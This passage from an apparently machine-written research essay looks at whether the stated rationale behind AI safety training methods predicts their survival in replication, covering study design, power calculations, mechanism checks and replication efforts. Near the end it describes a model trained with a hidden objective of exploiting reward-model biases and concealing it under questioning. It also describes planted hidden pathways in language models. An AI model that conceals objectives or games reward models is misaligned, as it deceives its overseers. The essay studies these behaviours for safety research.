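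Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could change, to test whether the choice of mechanism mattered or whether any long search would be enough.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
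| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself, not just to imitate particular answers. In the unrestricted search, most methods also steered the copy away from sycophancy first to make it a better teacher. Every search tried at least 150 methods, and the one limited to ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data tried the most but still came last. If the results were mostly luck, the four searches should have ended much closer together. There was only one search per restriction, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

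More complex methods were not clearly better. Complexity and scores both rose as the agents' searches went on, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between them weakened or reversed. Surprising methods had mixed results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a model rated as surprising, the best benchmark score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the audits, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was less safe than the ordinary one and barely safer than no training, despite its higher benchmark score.

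The study did not test agents that searched equally hard without a rationale, so it can't show how much a rationale helps. Its closest test removed the literature survey from a sycophancy search in which the agents also had no internet access. The best score was 20.7% without the survey and 29.4% with it. Each figure comes from a single search, and Chen and colleagues say that repeats of the same search differ by more than this gap. The survey contained both explanations and complete recipes, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show which had helped.

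## How to test whether a rationale predicts survival

To test whether methods with better rationales are more likely to survive, a team would have to study many methods, with rationales ranging from a hunch to a verified mechanism. People other than the inventors would have to change the implementation details.

### Choosing, rating and crossing the methods

Suppose a team collects 40 methods for reducing well-measured failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. Taking every method from one year's papers that meets fixed criteria would be fairer than picking famous ones, because a method often becomes famous by surviving a few retests.

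Raters then score each rationale before anyone retests the method. They see the inventors' explanation and any measurements of internal changes, but not the inventors' names or the safety scores. They answer specific questions, such as whether the explanation names an internal change, which settings should matter if it is correct, and where it predicts failure. Raters will still recognise some methods, and they should mark these so that the team can repeat the analysis with those methods excluded.

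A high rationale score might reflect only a general feeling that the method will work. Such feelings are weak predictors. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, research claims that later replicated had received somewhat higher confidence scores than those that failed, but most of the scores in the two groups overlapped. Raters should also give an overall forecast, so that the team can check whether adding the rationale score improves the prediction.

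The team then trains every method with every combination of two independently written codebases, three base models, two hyperparameter settings, two seeds and two data orders. That makes 48 runs per method and 1,920 in total, plus runs of plain training for comparison. Every method gets the same number of tuning trials in each codebase.

The team should compare each method's rationale score with the share of its gain that it keeps in the new settings. They should measure the original gain by running the inventors' own code with fresh seeds, because published gains are partly luck and using them would make almost every method's gain seem to shrink. The team should also report the loss in points, because the share is erratic when the original gain is small.

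This comparison is observational, since nobody can assign rationales to methods at random. Researchers who explain their methods well may also write better code. Pairing methods that target the same failure, had similar original gains and received similar tuning would reduce this problem but not remove it.

A smaller experiment could ask forecasters to predict which settings will break each method. A random half would see the rationale, while the others would see only the recipe and the original scores. Comparing the two groups' accuracy would show whether rationales help people predict failures. A rationale would also get credit if it correctly implied where its method won't work, as the argument for invariant risk minimisation did for many photo datasets. A developer might find that information more useful than a high average score.

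### Runs per arm

For a single method in a single setting, the question is how many runs it takes to tell the method from plain training. Suppose each arm of the comparison has n runs, and results vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

SE = σ√(2/n).

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is δ, the observed difference will exceed δ − 0.84 SE about 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the team therefore needs δ − 0.84 SE to be at least 1.96 SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

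n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

the standard formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers.

Chang and colleagues measured a spread of 3.44 points when the pretraining run and post-training seed both changed. With that spread, detecting a 5-point effect takes 8 runs per arm (7.4 rounded up), and detecting a 10-point effect takes 2 (1.9 rounded up).

The formula underestimates the runs needed when samples are this small, because it treats σ as known. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation when there are fewer than about 30 in each group. That calculation raises the numbers to 9 and 4 runs per arm. With two runs per arm, the chance of detecting a 10-point effect would be about 37%.

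The right σ depends on the experiment. *DACE* (2026) trains a model against an automated attacker and compares the result with an earlier method, using three seeds for each. The jailbreak success rates had standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.55 points and differed by 12.83 points between methods, so three seeds were enough. All the runs started from the same released model, so these standard deviations don't include random variation from pretraining. By contrast, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. A pilot with three runs gives a poor estimate of σ, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate.

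Measuring survival takes more runs than measuring a simple effect. To test whether a gain is smaller in one codebase than in another, the team has to compare two differences, which doubles the variance and therefore the runs needed per arm. Detecting a 5-point loss when σ is 3.44 takes about 15 runs in each of four arms, or 60 in total.

### More seeds cannot replace more methods

The full study has 1,920 runs, but its sample size for the main question is 40 methods, because all 48 runs of a method share one rationale. Counting each run as a separate test of the rationale would be like treating a pregnant animal and counting each of its young as a separate test of the treatment. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, checked a random sample of studies that treated parent animals and measured effects in their young. Only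 22% had replicated the correct unit, 46% had counted observations that weren't independent, and the rest didn't give enough information to judge.

Chang and colleagues give a formula that shows why extra runs at the wrong level help so little. If a team averages over B base models with P post-training seeds each, then

squared standard error = σ_B²/B + σ_P²/(BP),

where σ_B and σ_P are the standard deviations due to the base model and the post-training seed. Raising P shrinks only the second term. In their data, one base model with four post-training seeds had a standard error of 2.93 points, while two base models with one seed each had 2.43, although this took half as many post-training runs.

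Testing more methods can help more than running each method more times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of its gain a method keeps has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points among equally well explained methods, and that measuring this share for one method adds an error of 15 points. With 20 strongly and 20 weakly explained methods, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 30 points between the groups. Unlimited runs would remove the measurement error but lower that to only 27 points, while four times as many methods would lower it to 15.

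The codebases and base models are also only a sample of those that developers might use. Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem when they show every participant the same few pictures and draw conclusions about pictures in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends a single analysis that treats both participants and pictures as samples. The team would treat methods and settings the same way. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) notes that most sample-size formulas don't cover such designs, and suggests about 40 participants and 40 items for reaction-time experiments. Those numbers don't carry over to model training, but the team can simulate its design in advance with variances from a pilot.

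### Did the claimed change cause the effect?

A method can survive for reasons unrelated to its rationale, so the team should check the mechanism in several settings, not just in the inventors' original model.

When a method fails in a new codebase, the obvious check is whether the claimed internal change occurred. If the method is supposed to push harmful representations towards noise and they haven't moved, its core function was missing and the failure is weak evidence about the rationale.

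The team should then block the change and see whether the benefit disappears. Suppose plain training gives 60% refusals, the method gives 80%, and the method with the change blocked gives 65%. Blocking has removed 15 of the 20 points gained, or 75%. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

1 − (performance with the component disabled / original performance),

which here gives only 1 − 65/80 = 19%, because it includes refusals that the model would have made anyway. For a safety method, the share of the gain is more informative. They also recommend disabling random components of the same size as a control, since almost any damage to a model may change its behaviour. Producing the change without the rest of the method tests whether it is sufficient. Measuring unrelated behaviours tests whether the effect is specific.

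If the change causes the benefit, runs with a larger change should usually have a larger benefit. A correlation between the two is weak evidence when there are few runs. With ten runs, it has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A run that learned more of everything could also show both a larger change and a larger benefit, so deliberately setting the size of the change to several levels is a better test.

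The explanation itself may vary between seeds. For K seeds, Barez and colleagues measure cross-seed agreement as

(1/(K(K − 1))) Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits found with seed i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. If three seeds give similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three pairs, the agreement is 0.5. For sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, they report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning are usually stable, while rare ones vary. This is inconvenient for safety work, which is often about rare behaviour.

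The similarity measure also matters. Refusal directions from separate pretraining runs looked unrelated until Chang and colleagues rotated them, so without the rotation, cosine similarity would have been near zero even though the mechanism carried over quite well.

### Right answer, wrong mechanism

Blocking or inserting an internal change can mislead researchers, because it may put the model in a state that never occurs with normal text. For example, a common experiment takes a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" and replaces some of the model's activations with those from a similar prompt about a queen. If the model then continues with "she", researchers conclude that they have found where it represents gender, but the replacement may have activated a pathway that the model never normally uses.

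*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how well researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, covering pronouns and subject-verb agreement.

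Two common measures of unusual activations did not identify interventions that worked by the wrong route, though one might expect such interventions to produce more unusual activations. A detector's score here is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-route success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On pronouns, the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-route successes tended to have more normal activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small intervention was enough to activate a pathway.

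Liu and Chen's own test forces each unit in later layers back into the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units of the pathway left their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in some of these cases but was no better than guessing in one.

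A successful intervention is weaker evidence for a mechanism if someone optimised the intervention to succeed. On pronouns, when easily detectable kinds of pathway were present, trained interventions worked mainly through them in 81 to 100% of successes. Training favoured these shortcuts because they were easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5% in the smallest model, the only one on which Liu and Chen tried it.

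Most published mechanisms could still be right. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. But this check could have missed many interventions that succeeded by the wrong route, because it caught at most 2.6% of them when only the combination of units was unusual. In the most suspicious case, a restricted intervention in an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement relied on unusual activity in individual units.

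Mechanism checks also depend on implementation details. Liu and Chen repeated one configuration with the same code and seed on a different chip.

| | Original chip | Different chip |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that depended on a planted pathway | 246 of 1,024 | 66 of 853 |
| Score of Liu and Chen's test | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Score of an earlier test | 0.72 | 0.51 |

They attribute the differences to numerical steps whose results vary with the hardware, and report only averages over many configurations. Their main conclusions were the same with all three seeds on the larger models. But someone who ran only one configuration would have found the earlier test fairly good on the first chip and useless on the second.

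### Who reruns safety papers?

Researchers have mostly checked other people's safety papers as a side project. In *zroe1's shortform*, a forum user describes struggling to replicate several well-received papers, including one whose good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation. The post doesn't name the papers, so nobody can check the complaint. The user estimates that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper is, and that a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

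*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for such a team. Its members would write the code from scratch, following the paper exactly, and contact the authors if it didn't work. According to the plan, bounties are a doubtful approach because computing alone can cost thousands of dollars per paper and the reward for a replication is small. Most papers would probably hold up, with at most a couple of minor problems. One criterion for choosing papers is that they seem unlikely to replicate. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it would produce a higher failure rate than that of the whole field. A study of rationales needs a sample chosen without regard to expected failure.

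Missing materials are a major obstacle to replication. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine learning papers. The best agent overall succeeded with 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. Human replication is easier to interpret but also often fails. *RECLAIM* cites one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

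Code that runs may still fail to reproduce a paper's result. *PaperDoctor* (2026) automatically planned reproductions of results from papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Of 167 plans, 132 ran, but only 19 matched the reported number. In software engineering, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found only five of 69 studies fit for reproduction and couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, partly because companies had withdrawn the interfaces the studies relied on. The same can happen to safety studies of commercial models.

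An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against that result. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent failed on several papers even though the researchers were confident that the papers' results were sound.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative example. It describes a rebuilt version of a model that Anthropic had trained to have the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, which score answers during training. For example, the original model might add needless decimal places because reward models supposedly gave higher scores to answers with them. Four teams of people then tried to discover the original model's objective.

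Sheshadri and colleagues used the same documents about these biases but trained a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and replaced the original fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. The new model exploited biases it had never practised exploiting and, after further training, almost never admitted to its objective under automated questioning. The hidden objective therefore survived a change of base model and training algorithm.

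Two ways of uncovering the secret did not carry over to the new model. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation had exposed the secret in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and having it complete a description of an assistant's odd behaviour had exposed it in 11.4%. Both rates were near zero in the new model. The first drop means little, because the new model was sampled only 100 times per technique, and a true rate of 1.2% would give no successes about 30% of the time. The second drop is almost certainly real, but its cause is unclear because the team changed several things at once, including how it trained the model to keep the secret. Anyone who tested only the original model would have overrated at least one of the two techniques.

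### What a team could afford

The study can skip pretraining by using the same public base models as Chang and colleagues, which already include repeated runs. If post-training a small model takes half an hour on one chip, as in Chen and colleagues' search, the full 1,920 runs would take 960 chip-hours. Larger models would take far more, so a team could test all 40 methods on small models and a few, chosen at random, on a large one.

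Spreading the runs over more settings also reduces the computing needed. Suppose a method's gain has a standard deviation of 4 points between settings (an invented figure) and 3.44 between runs in the same setting. The standard error of the method's average gain is then 2.5 points with four runs in each of three settings, but 1.5 with one run in each of twelve, for the same computing. The design above has twelve combinations of codebase, base model and hyperparameters, so one run in each would cut the total to 480 runs. The team would still need to repeat runs in a few settings to measure run noise, and should vary the seed and data order separately there. All methods can share the same plain-training runs as a baseline. An unusually good or bad baseline run would then shift every method's gain in that setting by the same amount, which matters less when comparing methods with each other.

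Labor would probably cost more than computing. The design needs two independent versions of each of the 40 methods, which would take 800 to 2,000 hours to write at 10 to 25 hours per version. Agents could write the first drafts, but their record on papers without code suggests that someone would have to check each draft. Reusing the inventors' code would save most of this work, but then the study couldn't show whether the methods survive a new codebase.

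A team that can test only one method can't find out whether a rationale predicts survival in general, but it can test that method's rationale. It can train models with the full method, with the method minus the part that supposedly makes it work, and with plain training, using the same data and about nine runs of each. If removing that part makes no difference, the rationale is probably wrong, even if the method works in every run.
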